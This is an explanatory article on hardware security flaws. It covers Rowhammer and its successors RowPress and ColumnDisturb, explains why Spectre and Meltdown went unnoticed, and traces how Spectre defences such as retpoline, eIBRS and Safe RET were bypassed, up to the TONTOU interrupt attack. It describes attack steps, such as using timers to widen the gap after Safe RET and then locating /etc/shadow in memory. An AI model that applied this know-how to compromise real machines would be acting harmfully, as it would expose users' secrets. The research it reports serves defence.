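Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, all of which had DDR3 memory. Of eight laptops of the same model with memory from the same supplier, two flipped bits and six did not. They warned that the sample was too small to be representative and that a machine without flips was not necessarily safe. In these tests they hammered random pairs of addresses. They had also found a stronger method, double-sided hammering, which uses the rows on both sides of the victim row. On many machines, only this method produced flips in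 a reasonable time, so the laptop tests probably missed some vulnerable machines. They ran the page-table attack as an ordinary Linux program on a machine with plenty of free memory, and expected that running it on a heavily loaded computer or in a browser's sandbox would take more work.

### Newer chips need fewer activations

Manufacturers fit more memory on a chip by making the cells smaller and packing them more closely. Smaller cells hold less charge, and cells that are closer together disturb each other more. In *Revisiting RowHammer*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in 1,580 chips of three types: DDR3, its successor DDR4, and LPDDR4, a low-power type. They turned off refresh and every defence they could, and used double-sided hammering throughout. The table gives the lowest threshold they found in each group.

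| Type of chip | Activations of each aggressor row | Total activations |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3, older | 69,200 | 138,400 |
| DDR3, newer | 22,400 | 44,800 |
| DDR4, older | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| DDR4, newer | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| LPDDR4, larger cells | 16,800 | 33,600 |
| LPDDR4, smaller cells | 4,800 | 9,600 |

The 2014 paper counted activations of a single row, so its figure of 139,000 should be compared with the totals in the last column. The lowest total is 9,600, about a fourteenth of the 2014 figure. At 60 nanoseconds per activation, the usual rate for LPDDR4, an attacker would need about 0.6 milliseconds to reach it. The cells may flip after even fewer activations, because LPDDR4 chips have built-in error correction that hides single flips, and the researchers couldn't turn it off.

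Thresholds did not fall steadily for every manufacturer. One manufacturer's lowest threshold rose from 24,000 activations per row in its newer DDR3 chips to 87,000 in its older DDR4 chips, then fell to 40,000 in its newer DDR4 chips. Many DDR3 chips had no bit flips even after 150,000 activations of each row, but every DDR4 and LPDDR4 chip had some. The disturbance also spread further in the newest LPDDR4 chips, where bits flipped as far as five rows from an aggressor row. In the DDR3 and DDR4 chips, it reached only the rows directly beside one.

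### RowPress and ColumnDisturb

In 2014 Kim and colleagues also tried opening a row once and reading it many times before closing it. No bits flipped in the three modules they used, and they concluded that repeated opening and closing caused the errors. *RowPress* (Luo, Olgun and colleagues, 2023) showed that keeping a row open can flip bits too.

They tested 164 DDR4 chips from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A Rowhammer attack normally closes each row as soon as possible, after about 36 nanoseconds. At 80 °C, keeping the row open for 7.8 microseconds, the usual time between two refresh commands, reduced the number of activations needed for the first bit flip by a factor of 17.6 on average. At 70.2 microseconds, the longest time the DDR4 standard allows, the factor was 159.4. In extreme cases a single activation was enough, but only if the row stayed open for 30 milliseconds, hundreds of times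 longer than the standard permits.

RowPress has a different cause from Rowhammer and affects different cells. Less than 0.013% of the cells that flipped under RowPress also flipped under Rowhammer, so a list of cells vulnerable to one is almost useless for finding those vulnerable to the other. RowPress can also escape a defence that looks for frequent activations. If each activation lasts 70.2 microseconds, only about 900 fit into a refresh period, far below any threshold in the table above. Luo and colleagues demonstrated RowPress on an ordinary computer whose memory had built-in protection against Rowhammer. Their program read many different parts of one row in succession, which made the controller keep the row open, and it flipped bits where a conventional Rowhammer program could not.

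The negative result from 2014 may have been correct. It came from three DDR3 modules tested at a lower temperature, and RowPress gets worse as cells shrink. According to *ColumnKeeper* (2026), RowPress can affect every row in newer chips, compared with about 60% of rows in older chips from the same manufacturer.

Rowhammer and RowPress both disturb rows close to the aggressor row. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports an effect that spreads down the columns, along the bitlines. It occurs whether the attacker opens a row repeatedly or keeps it open. The disturbance reached cells in as many as three subarrays, the blocks of rows that make up a bank. The tests covered 216 DDR4 chips and four chips of HBM2, a stacked type of memory. Some chips lost bits within the normal refresh period under normal operating conditions. A defence that refreshes only the rows beside the aggressor row would leave most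 of the exposed cells unprotected.

Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of the three effects reaches in *A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance*. Rowhammer and RowPress flipped bits mostly in the few rows nearest the aggressor. ColumnDisturb flipped fewer bits per row, but did so roughly evenly throughout the subarray. The number of flips per row dropped abruptly at the subarray's boundary, because only about half of the bitlines in the next subarray share their amplifiers with the first. The tests were run at 85 °C with 4 seconds between refreshes, about 60 times the normal period. The results are good evidence of how the disturbance spreads, but not of how many bits an attacker could flip in normal use.

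### Repairs came before a full explanation

In 2014 Kim and colleagues showed that switching a wordline on and off caused the errors, but not how it drained the cells. They suggested three possibilities. The wordline might briefly open the gates in the next row a little, charge might flow through a faulty connection between cells, or fast-moving charge carriers might enter the neighbouring row. The industry didn't wait for an answer before developing defences, and Seaborn and Dullien noted in 2015 that the LPDDR4 standard included a way to refresh the neighbours of a heavily used row. Designers of such defences have relied on measurements of when chips fail.

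*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (July 2026) compared the leading physical models with measurements from DDR4 chips and found that the models did not explain all the main observations. The models depend on the layout of the cells. In modern chips, two cells in adjacent rows share a small area of silicon. A victim cell therefore has a neighbouring wordline on one side, which controls the other cell in its area, and a passing wordline on the other side, which only runs past.

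When the neighbouring wordline switches on, defects in the silicon, known as traps, capture electrons. When it switches off, the traps release them and some drift into the victim's capacitor. A full capacitor, which here always represents a 1, has a positive voltage. The extra electrons lower that voltage and can turn the 1 into a 0. The passing wordline can turn a 0 into a 1, because it pulls electrons out of the victim cell and not all of them return.

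Real chips behaved this way as long as the researchers hammered only one side. The two kinds of wordline alternate from cell to cell along a row, so the two kinds of flip should alternate too. The flips matched this pattern perfectly in every module but one, where the match was 99.7%.

The models failed in three other cases:

- Under double-sided hammering, they predicted that flips from 1 to 0 would become easier and flips from 0 to 1 harder. The chips showed both kinds, and flips from 0 to 1 appeared first.
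- They predicted that keeping the neighbouring wordline on for a long time would turn 0s into 1s. The researchers saw no such flips under normal operating conditions.
- They predicted that keeping a row open slightly longer would at first raise the number of activations needed, because the Rowhammer and RowPress effects would partly cancel. In the chips, the number fell steadily.

New simulations in the same paper agree with the behaviour of the chips in all three cases, but the supporting evidence is stronger for some than for others. In the simulations of double-sided hammering, the position of the trap determines which way a cell flips. If so, few cells should flip both ways, and fewer than 7% of the affected cells in the tested modules did. For the missing RowPress flips, measurements of real transistors showed that the leakage was too weak at normal voltages to cause them. The third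 case is less certain, because the simulation matches the chips only if a particular kind of defect is rare enough in the silicon, and the paper doesn't measure how common it is. The paper also suggests that flips from 1 to 0 outnumber the others after heavy hammering because manufacturing may leave more traps near the neighbouring wordline, but nobody had yet measured this directly.

Bai and colleagues question another part of the earlier simulations, which kept the bitline at the halfway voltage used between accesses. During a real access, the amplifiers drive the bitline to either zero or full voltage. The researchers measured about nine times as much leakage from a full cell when the bitline was at zero, even though the cell's gate was closed. They attribute ColumnDisturb, and most of the damage from RowPress, to this leakage. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* used the halfway voltage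 for simplicity and attributes RowPress to the electric field of the open wordline. Bai and colleagues' account covers all three effects, but they leave the development of a validated predictive model to later work.

Engineers currently have to test a chip to find its hammer threshold, the smallest number of activations that causes a bit flip. Hammering the chip heavily and counting the flips is quicker than searching for that number, but *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* warns that the count is a poor guide to the threshold in double-sided attacks. The first flips are mostly from 0 to 1, while those after heavy hammering are mostly from 1 to 0, and the two kinds have different causes. A chip with relatively few flips in the quick test could therefore still have a low threshold.

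## Why the flaws went unnoticed

Spectre and Meltdown were about two decades old when researchers made them public in January 2018, because the features they exploit reached personal computers in the mid-1990s. Rowhammer is often grouped with them as a decades-old bug, but it is a recent flaw in a much older design. DRAM chips went on sale in 1970, and manufacturers soon learned that memory cells could disturb each other, but the effect became exploitable only around 2010, once the cells had shrunk far enough.

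| | Speculative execution | Rowhammer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable products on sale | Mid-1990s | 2010 |
| Manufacturers known to be aware | June 2017 | 2012 |
| Public description | January 2018 | 2014 |
| Public demonstration of an attack | January 2018 | March 2015 |

The first row is the least certain. The oldest Intel processors that Kocher and colleagues tested were from the 2012 Ivy Bridge generation, and the claim about earlier ones is inferred from their design. For Rowhammer, 2010 is the date of the oldest vulnerable module in the 2014 survey. *RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) dates the survey's modules to between 2008 and 2014, and an older chip outside the sample may also have had weak cells. The table also leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret.

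### Partial warnings about processors

The earliest warning that people now cite is by Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995), in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*. They did the work under a US National Security Agency programme that evaluated products for secure use. They described features of Intel's architecture that could cause trouble in secure systems, and errors in particular versions of the chips. They also warned of a covert timing channel through the cache and the translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recent page-table lookups.

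A covert channel lets two cooperating programs pass information that the system's rules forbid them to share. For example, a program with access to secret files could signal a 1 by filling the cache and a 0 by leaving it alone, and a second program could read the signal with a clock. In a Spectre or Meltdown attack, by contrast, the victim is not designed to send anything. Sibert and colleagues also presented their paper in May 1995, eight months before the Pentium Pro manual appeared, so they were not describing the flaws of 2018.

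Their general complaint, that people examined hardware protection much less closely than software, has held up better. They argued that this was becoming harder to justify as hardware grew more complex. The warning did circulate. In April 1996 somebody sent the abstract to a mailing list in a post titled *Re: trusting the processor chip* (1996).

Percival's 2005 paper *Cache missing For Fun And Profit* showed that a cache could leak data even when no program was deliberately sending it. Intel's Pentium 4 could run two threads at once on one core, and they shared the core's closest data cache, which had only 128 lines. Percival found that one thread could spy on the other by observing its effect on the cache. Moghimi recalls in Computer Architecture Today that people mostly regarded such attacks as an isolated problem for cryptography. The accepted solution protected some keys and left the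 processor unchanged. It was to write cryptographic software differently, for instance by avoiding table lookups whose position depends on the key.

By 2016 researchers had built covert channels from caches, branch predictors, the memory bus and even chip temperature. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) tested whether a system could close such channels by clearing the processor's internal state. Clearing all the caches did not fully close the cache channels on Arm or x86 processors. On recent Intel processors they found no effective way to clear the branch predictor, so traces of one program remained there when the next one ran. They used these traces to send messages between programs, and Spectre's second variant uses them to steer a victim program's speculative execution.

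Another group of researchers was studying the kernel. Apple began placing the kernel at a random address in 2012, and Linux in 2014, so that attackers would not know where to find things in it. In August 2016, Anders Fogh and Daniel Gruss showed at Black Hat, a large security conference, that an ordinary program could still find them. They timed an instruction that requests data in advance. The time it takes depends on the page table, even when the address belongs to the kernel.

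Gruss and his colleagues at Graz University of Technology in Austria then developed a defence called KAISER, which removes nearly all of the kernel's pages from the page table while an ordinary program is running. They designed it to hide the kernel's location, but it also stops most of Meltdown, because a program can't read pages that its table does not contain. Nobody had published Meltdown when they presented KAISER in mid-2017. Black Hat had turned down their proposal for a talk about KAISER.

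Fogh came closest to finding Meltdown. On 28 July 2017 he published a blog post about trying to read kernel memory from an ordinary program. His method was essentially the one Meltdown uses, but he could not recover any data and described the result as negative. He did find signs that the processor carried on with later instructions after the forbidden read.

### Several discoveries in seven months

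Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. In a footnote to his 2018 post, he explained that the report did not include Meltdown. He and his colleagues had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly and thought it unlikely. They later tested the idea and reported Meltdown to the manufacturers shortly before Fogh's post appeared.

Two other teams found Meltdown before it became public. One was Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher at the German company Cyberus Technology, and the other was Gruss, Moritz Lipp, Michael Schwarz and Stefan Mangard in Graz. Paul Kocher, a cryptographer who had published early work on timing attacks in the 1990s, found Spectre independently of Horn.

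These discoveries were less independent than they look. Lipp and colleagues say that conversations with Fogh in 2016 led them to Meltdown, and that they began to investigate because of the activity around KAISER that followed Horn's report. Linux developers were adopting this defence even though it slowed computers down and its stated purpose was only to hide the kernel's location. In November 2017 the researcher Alex Ionescu noticed a similar change in Windows 10. Anyone who followed such work closely could guess that the developers knew of a more serious problem.

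The manufacturers had planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but they did so on 3 January because news sites had begun to report on the changes to Linux.

### From a manageable fault to a security flaw

Kim and colleagues trace manufacturers' knowledge of disturbance errors back to the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip. Manufacturers designed circuits that isolated cells from one another (Kim and colleagues cite patents from 1977 and 1991) and tested finished chips for the errors that remained. One production test, called "hammer", wrote to each cell a thousand times and checked that its neighbours had not changed.

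A thousand writes is far below the 139,000 activations that Kim and colleagues needed to flip a bit in their most sensitive module. At 50 nanoseconds per activation, a tester working one row at a time could open each of the 262,144 rows in a 2-gigabyte memory a thousand times in about 13 seconds, but would need about half an hour to open each one 139,000 times. Even then, a single pass would miss some weak cells, and Kim and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search could take several days or more.

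Engineers had already studied repeated access for other reasons, in work that Kim and colleagues cite. In 2010 Chia and colleagues reported that switching a wordline on and off for hundreds of hours could damage it permanently. In 2012 Huang and colleagues found that switching a wordline could speed up the flow of charge between two cells that a manufacturing fault had joined. Neither result concerned healthy cells losing data within a single refresh period.

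Intel knew about Rowhammer by 2012, when it filed several patent applications that mentioned "row hammer". A paper by FuturePlus, a maker of memory test equipment, describes two of them. In one, the memory controller counts how often each row is opened and reports any row whose count passes a threshold. In the other, the controller gives the memory chip the address of that row, and the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows. The applications were confidential at first, and the earliest became public in January 2014, while Kim and colleagues' paper was under review.

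In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) recalls how his group came to write that paper. The group had studied the effects of shrinking memory cells since late 2010 and had built its own test equipment. It was also working on flash memory, used in solid-state drives, where reads were already known to disturb nearby cells, and its members wondered how common the same problem was in DRAM. Mutlu and three of his students spent the summer of 2012 at Intel and began their Rowhammer tests then. In May 2013 they submitted a paper to MICRO, a leading conference on processor design, which rejected it. ISCA accepted a stronger version for 2014, although two of its six reviewers voted against it.

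The delay in discovering Rowhammer was fairly short. Two years passed between the oldest known vulnerable module and Intel's patent applications, and another two before Kim and colleagues published their paper. But engineers who knew that programs could corrupt memory did not publicly treat this as a security problem, which needs more explanation. Seaborn and Dullien found that the LPDDR4 memory standard included two defences and used the term "victim row", but apart from Kim and colleagues' paper, none of the public material they had seen discussed security. They suggested that manufacturers had thought of Rowhammer as a reliability problem that was too difficult to exploit.

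That is an outsider's guess, and Intel's engineers may have understood more than they wrote down. But security researchers had good reason to take bit flips seriously, because in 2003 Govindavajhala and Appel had shown how a program could use random memory errors to escape from a Java virtual machine, which is designed to confine untrusted code. Seaborn and Dullien's own attacks followed within a year of the 2014 paper.

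### What the manuals and the tests left out

In *Beyond Spectre* (2019), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, Andrew Myers of Cornell University blamed the way engineers specify hardware. They design a computer in layers, such as the processor, the operating system and the applications, and each layer relies on a specification of the one below it. A layer is correct if it does only what its specification allows. Myers explained that before Spectre, people generally thought a correct layer was also secure, but the specifications left out timing.

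This explanation fits Spectre and Meltdown well but doesn't fit Rowhammer. A chip that lost a bit between refreshes violated an explicit guarantee in the DDR3 standard, and a test that checked only for correctness could have caught the fault.

Engineers designed all the tests around expected faults and normal use. Moghimi describes the limits of this approach for processors. Most of the testing effort comes before the chip is manufactured, when engineers can usually examine only some of its components and can't run realistic software. Several buffers in Intel's processors passed every such check but leaked data only in combination with microcode and software, which is how the data sampling attacks arose. The memory manufacturers' thousand-write test may likewise have been reasonable for ordinary programs, but an attacker can choose a sequence of accesses that no ordinary program would produce.

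Ernie Brickell, who had led a security review team at Intel, gave the workshop a more specific reason. His team examined proposals for new security features and anything else new that might affect security, and it found and fixed many problems. It did not review features that Intel had carried over from older chips, so it would not normally have covered speculative execution, which was old by then. His account concerns one company, and he did not say that a review of older features would have found Spectre.

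Looking again at old processor designs would have helped, but even a perfect review of DRAM's design in 2000 might have found nothing exploitable, because the memory cells had not yet shrunk enough. For memory, somebody had to repeat the old tests on each new generation of chips, with more activations.

### Who was looking, and what they could see

Jacob, Casey and Melaragno (2025), in *Cybersecurity Architecture*, blame a lack of contact between people who design hardware and people who work on security. They quote a doctoral student who had worked in both fields and found that neither group knew much about the other's subject. John Manferdelli, who chaired the workshop panel, similarly argued that most people in the field don't understand how hardware and software depend on each other, and that software designers rely on manufacturers to make devices secure.

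The history of Rowhammer supports this explanation. Memory engineers knew about the errors and security researchers knew how to exploit errors, but only a public paper brought their knowledge together. The evidence is more mixed for speculative execution, because at least some of the relevant expertise was inside Intel, where Brickell led research on cache side channels.

Jacob and colleagues also dispute the usual view that speculation is the fundamental cause of Spectre and Meltdown. They blame the decision to let an ordinary program name addresses that don't belong to it, which designers made for convenience. If the kernel's addresses did not exist for the program, there would be no forbidden read to exploit. This is a good argument about Meltdown, and KAISER works on much the same principle. It is weaker for Spectre, because in variant 1 the victim reads its own memory at an address it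 is entitled to use. Jacob and colleagues propose separate protected areas for different threads within one program, but this would help only where programmers had divided the program up in advance.

Secrecy made the search harder for outsiders in both cases. Horn had to work out how Intel's branch predictor behaved. Kim and colleagues had to infer how Intel's controllers assigned addresses to memory banks, and asked manufacturers to disclose which rows were physically next to each other. Seaborn and Dullien looked for public information on which memory chips and controllers had defences, but found little. On one laptop, they produced bit flips in under five minutes, but the same test took almost 40 minutes after they installed the latest update to its built-in software. They suspected that the manufacturer had quietly increased the refresh rate, although the update may have come after the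 2014 paper.

But secrecy can't explain why the manufacturers didn't find Spectre, since they had the designs. Making a design public doesn't guarantee that its flaws will be found quickly, either. Brickell pointed out at the workshop that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose code anyone can read, had contained flaws for years before anyone noticed them.

In a passage he repeated in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote of the insecure hardware, "What's surprising is that it took 20 years to discover it." He argued that processor designers, in their rush to make computers faster, did not think about security and lacked the expertise to find such flaws. He thought people with that expertise had little reason to examine processors because they were finding plenty of ordinary software bugs.

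Schneier's point about easier bugs is plausible for Spectre and Meltdown, but it is hard to test because nobody counted how many researchers looked at processors and gave up. It explains little about Rowhammer, which became public within about four years of the first vulnerable chips. His remark about speed has a closer parallel in memory, where manufacturers were competing to fit more cells on a chip. Manferdelli spoke of "the tyranny of performance and capability" and noted that companies can measure speed but not security. Such pressure helps explain why manufacturers built vulnerable products and did not want to slow them down, but not why outside researchers missed the flaws.

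Part of the delay may reflect how people used computers. Manferdelli recalled that in the 1980s a machine could be closed off from the network, and that designers thought completely secure hardware was neither possible nor necessary. A timing attack needs hostile code on the victim's machine. Such code became a common danger only when browsers routinely ran code from websites and data centres began to put several customers on one computer. Few attackers could therefore have used Spectre during some of the two decades it went unnoticed.

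Two of these explanations fit both cases best. Hardware engineers and security researchers had too little contact with each other, and manufacturers did not test their products against malicious programs.

### Search effort and calendar time

If researchers had been looking for flaws in speculative execution at a steady rate since 1996, several discoveries in one year would be a remarkable coincidence. About 21 years passed before Horn's report. At a rate of one discovery in 21 years, the expected number in the seven months between his report and the public announcement is

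7 / (21 × 12) ≈ 0.03

In fact, two more teams found Meltdown in those seven months. The calculation is crude because it relies on a single earlier discovery and treats the teams as independent. The teams shared some ideas, and the hurried work on KAISER was a hint to anyone watching. Even so, the rate of discovery had clearly risen a great deal.

One reason is that the necessary tools and ideas had become available. By 2017 researchers could reliably infer what was in a cache by timing memory accesses, and they knew that the branch predictor held traces of other programs and that some instructions behaved differently for different kernel addresses. More people also had the right skills. Mutlu credits Rowhammer with part of this growth, because it showed that faults in ordinary hardware were widespread and exploitable. He isn't a neutral judge of his own paper's influence, but at least one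 case fits his claim, since Gruss had worked on a way to trigger Rowhammer from JavaScript before he helped discover Meltdown.

The 21 years in which the flaws went unnoticed were therefore weak evidence that processors were safe, because so few people had seriously tried to break them in this way. Even a serious attempt could wrongly suggest that they were safe. Fogh had the right idea and skills, but his experiment failed. Horn and his colleagues considered the same idea and at first thought it unlikely to work.

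More searching would not have uncovered Rowhammer earlier in the same way. Researchers who hammered memory chips in 2005 would probably have found few or no errors, and they would have been right to conclude that those chips were fairly safe. But their results would have been little evidence about the safety of the chips on sale in 2012.

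## Repairs to speculative execution and the attacks that got past them

The research that exposed Spectre and Meltdown continued after the first repairs, and much of it tested those repairs. The repair for the original Meltdown attack has held up well. Spectre's second variant has needed a new repair every year or two, and in August and September 2026 researchers published two more attacks that leaked data from machines with the standard defences switched on.

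### Meltdown: a second page table, then new silicon

KAISER, the defence from Graz that removes most of the kernel from a program's page table, became the standard software repair for Meltdown. Linux adopted it under the name kernel page-table isolation, and Microsoft and Apple made similar changes.

Each process then has two page tables. One lists the program's own pages and the few kernel pages that the processor needs to enter the kernel. The other also lists the rest of the kernel, and the processor uses it only while kernel code is running. But the processor has to switch tables at every system call and interrupt, and again on return. This slows down a program that reads thousands of small files, but hardly affects one that mostly does arithmetic.

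Intel's later chips, such as Whiskey Lake, no longer needed the second page table to stop Meltdown, but Foreshadow and the data sampling attacks needed separate repairs. Against Foreshadow, Linux changes the address bits in page-table entries marked as absent so that the entries point beyond the installed memory. Software that runs virtual machines also clears the L1 cache before running one. Against data sampling, Intel issued microcode that lets the kernel overwrite the leaking buffers before it returns to a program. Engineers could fix each of these leaks in the next chip design.

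### Variant 1: one bounds check at a time

Manufacturers did not plan to remove Spectre completely from their hardware and recommended software changes instead. *TONTOU*, a 2026 paper by Trujillo and Yan that also reviews the earlier defences, describes two ways to protect a bounds check against variant 1.

The simpler way is to put a barrier instruction straight after the check. The processor then waits for the result of the check before it runs anything else. The alternative is to mask the index. The program calculates a mask by arithmetic, without a branch, so the processor has nothing to predict. The mask consists entirely of 1s if x is less than the array's length and entirely of 0s if it is not. The program combines the two before it uses x:

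    x = x AND mask

In the earlier example, the array had 16 items and the attacker supplied x = 4,000. The mask is then 0, so x becomes 0 and the transient instructions read the first item of the array instead of the secret. They have to wait for the masked value rather than use the original x, and the processor can't compute the masked value until the array's length arrives.

Both methods protect only the code where developers apply them. A kernel offers hundreds of system calls, and its developers look for vulnerable checks by hand or with tools that search for known patterns. A compiler could automatically put a barrier after every branch, but Canella and colleagues cite slowdowns of 62% and 74.8% for this. Developers therefore leave most branches without barriers, and any vulnerable check they miss remains open to attack.

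### Browsers: from masking to site isolation

Browser makers can't review each bounds check by hand, because every website has its own code. Hadad and Afek (2018) explained that a malicious script could read all the memory mapped in the browser's process, which at the time might include data from other sites.

Google's engineers first tried to protect secrets within the process, using Chrome's imprecise clock and masks that the JavaScript compiler added. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues reported on this work in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019). They concluded that no known set of software defences was enough on existing hardware, and that untrusted code could read all the memory in its own process. Attackers can get around the imprecise clock by repeating their measurements, even without building a better one. Masks address only some of the variants, and the engineers found no workable software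 defence against variant 4, in which a read runs ahead of an earlier write.

Chrome therefore adopted site isolation, which runs each website in a separate process. A script may still be able to read everything in its process, but that process contains only data from the script's own site. The extra processes use more memory.

*ret2spec* (2018), an attack on the prediction of function returns, supports Google's decision. Existing operating system countermeasures could also stop this attack between processes, but the researchers could still use it in a browser to read memory outside the area set aside for JavaScript. Adoption has been slow elsewhere. Firefox had still not fully deployed site isolation in September 2026, according to *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), in which the security research group VUSec describes a newer attack.

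### Variant 2: a chain of repairs

Site isolation works only if one process can't steer another's speculative execution, but variant 2 makes such steering possible. The table lists the main defences against variant 2, what each depended on, and the attack that got past it.

| Defence | What it depended on | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | The processor predicts returns only from recent calls | Retbleed (2022) |
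| eIBRS | Programs can't influence the kernel's predictions if the two are kept apart | Branch History Injection (2022) |
| jmp2ret | It is enough to clean the prediction for one shared return when the kernel starts | Inception (2023) |
| Clearing the branch history | The kernel's own branches do not train the predictor in a harmful way | Training Solo (2025) |
| eIBRS | The processor assigns every prediction to the right privilege level | Branch Privilege Injection (2025) |
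| Safe RET and clearing the branch history | Nothing hostile happens between cleaning the predictor and using it | TONTOU (2026) |

**Retpoline and Retbleed.** A retpoline replaces each indirect jump with a function return, because processors predict returns differently. Every function call adds an address to a small store called the return stack buffer, and every return takes the latest address from it as the prediction. The retpoline first makes a call, which puts the address of a harmless loop in the buffer. It then overwrites the return address in memory with the intended destination and executes a return. The processor speculatively runs the harmless loop until it has read the real destination, so the attacker's training of the branch target buffer has no effect. AMD first recommended a simpler defence, a barrier before each indirect jump, but adopted retpolines after researchers found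 the barrier insufficient.

*Retbleed* (Wikner and Razavi, 2022) showed that processors do not always predict returns from the return stack buffer. On affected Intel processors, a long series of returns could empty the buffer, and the processor then used other predictions that an attacker could train. On AMD processors, an attacker could create an entry in the branch target buffer that the processor confused with the return. For Intel processors, kernel developers made the kernel track call depth and refill the buffer before it ran out. AMD's response, jmp2ret, sends every return in the kernel through one shared return instruction and cleans its prediction each time the processor enters the kernel.

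**eIBRS and Branch History Injection.** Newer Intel processors have a hardware defence called eIBRS (enhanced Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation), which keeps predictions learned from ordinary programs separate from the kernel's. AMD has a similar feature. But eIBRS did not separate the record of recent branches, which the processor also uses to predict indirect jumps. In a Branch History Injection attack, a program runs a chosen series of branches and then makes a system call. The altered history causes the processor to use a prediction that belongs to a different jump in the kernel. The attacker can send the kernel only to places it already jumps to, but one of them may contain a usable gadget.

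People first thought this attack worked only if an ordinary user could load eBPF programs, which Linux could forbid. InSpectre Gadget, a 2024 paper that introduced a tool for finding exploitable code, demonstrated a leak of kernel memory at 3.5 KB/s without eBPF. Intel then recommended that the kernel clear the branch history whenever it starts running, using a software loop on older processors and a hardware setting on newer ones.

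**jmp2ret and Inception.** AMD processors may also predict a branch at an address that contains no branch. *Inception* (Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi, 2023) used this to plant a false prediction that a certain place in the kernel contained a call. When the kernel got there, the processor added an address to the return stack buffer before it detected that there was no call. By making the false call lead back to itself, the researchers filled several places in the buffer with an address of their choice. jmp2ret did not help, because it had cleaned the prediction for the shared return earlier, when the kernel started running. AMD replaced it with Safe RET, which makes a real call immediately before each return and so puts a safe address at the top of the buffer.

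**Training Solo.** The kernel's own branches can still train the predictor even when the history is cleared and programs are perfectly separated from the kernel. Training Solo causes harmful collisions between predictions from within the kernel. Some of its attacks use classic BPF, an older and simpler relative of eBPF that ordinary programs can still use. Training Solo leaked kernel memory from recent Intel processors at up to 17 KB/s, about eleven times the rate of Horn's variant 2 attack in 2018. Intel recommended clearing the history after classic BPF programs run and introduced an instruction that acts as a barrier for branch history. AMD believed the techniques did not apply to its products, according to a May 2025 notice reposted by the server manufacturer MiTAC Computing.

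**Branch Privilege Injection.** eIBRS also has a timing problem. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi point out in *Branch Privilege Injection* that the predictor receives a branch's outcome and the current privilege level asynchronously, so it may process them in the wrong order. If a program executes a branch and then enters the kernel quickly enough, the processor can record the program's branch as one of the kernel's.

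*Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) presents two more Spectre variants, both built on Branch History Injection. VMScape (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025) lets a virtual machine steer indirect jumps in ordinary programs on its host. On an AMD Zen 4 machine, it read 32 bytes per second from the memory of the program that manages virtual machines, which was enough to expose disk encryption keys.

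Engineers' usual last resort is the indirect branch predictor barrier (IBPB), a command that discards existing predictions, but it has also had flaws. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (grsecurity, 2024) describes how the barrier left some return predictions in place on Intel processors.

### TONTOU: the gap between cleaning and use

Trujillo, the first author of *Inception*, later moved to MIT, where he and Mengjia Yan looked for a weakness common to the repairs. Most of the repairs either clean the predictor or keep the attacker's entries apart from the kernel's, some when the kernel starts running and others immediately before each branch. There is always a gap between cleaning a prediction and using it, and the designers had assumed that an attacker could not interfere during that time.

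Trujillo and Yan call attacks on this gap TONTOU, short for "time of neutralization to time of use". The name comes from a software bug in which a program checks something, such as a file's permissions, and an attacker changes it before the program uses it. Inception and some of the Training Solo attacks also fit the definition, but they worked only against defences that clean the predictor when the kernel starts. Safe RET leaves a gap of just two instructions, or tens of nanoseconds according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*.

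The researchers used interrupts to get into the gap. An event such as a key press or an expiring timer can trigger an interrupt, which makes the processor pause its current work and run a short kernel routine called the interrupt handler. Interrupts can occur almost anywhere in the kernel's code, and people had treated them as harmless because the handler is part of the kernel. But ordinary Linux programs can set timers with nanosecond resolution, so an attacker has some control over when an interrupt occurs.

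The attack on an AMD Zen 2 processor works like this:

1. The attacker uses the Inception method to plant false predictions at an address that the processor passes near the end of the interrupt handler.
2. The attacker sets a timer and repeatedly makes a system call that writes data. A second thread on the same core keeps pushing the Safe RET code out of the nearby caches, which slows that code down and widens the gap.
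3. The kernel reaches a return, and Safe RET puts a safe address at the top of the return stack buffer.
4. The timer runs out before the kernel executes the return. The interrupt handler runs, and the false predictions fill the buffer with the attacker's address.
5. The handler finishes and the kernel executes its return. The processor speculatively jumps to the attacker's gadget, which leaves a trace of the secret in the cache.

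The timing is fairly easy to get right, because a program can repeat the attempt any number of times. With the system call the researchers chose, between 5% and 12% of interrupts fell in the gap. In about 2% of attempts, the attacker also controlled the registers the gadget needed.

To read useful data, the researchers first had to find where Linux had placed the kernel and the map of physical memory. They succeeded in all ten attempts, taking a median of 548 seconds. They then read 4,096 bytes of random test data at an average of 5.47 bytes per second, with an accuracy of 91.97%. At that rate, copying the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory would take about a century, so an attacker needs to know which parts of memory to read.

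The researchers targeted /etc/shadow, the Linux file that stores a scrambled version, or hash, of the administrator's password. An attacker can make the kernel load this file into memory by attempting to log in. The file starts at the beginning of a memory page and its first word is "root", so the researchers only had to check the start of each page. They shortened the search by filling more than 10 gigabytes of memory with their own marked pages, which they could skip. They ran the attack ten times, averaging 18 minutes each, and found the file in five runs. An attacker who obtains the hash still has to work out the password from it, which may be impossible if the password is strong.

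Trujillo and Yan also tested three other processors to see whether interrupts could cause wrong predictions. They used a kernel module containing code written for the experiment and made 100 runs of 100,000 tries on each machine.

| Processor | Defence | Successful tries per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Safe RET | 750 |
| AMD Zen 4 | Safe RET | 0 |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Software loop that clears the branch history | 37 |
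| Intel Arrow Lake | Hardware setting that isolates the branch history | 220 |

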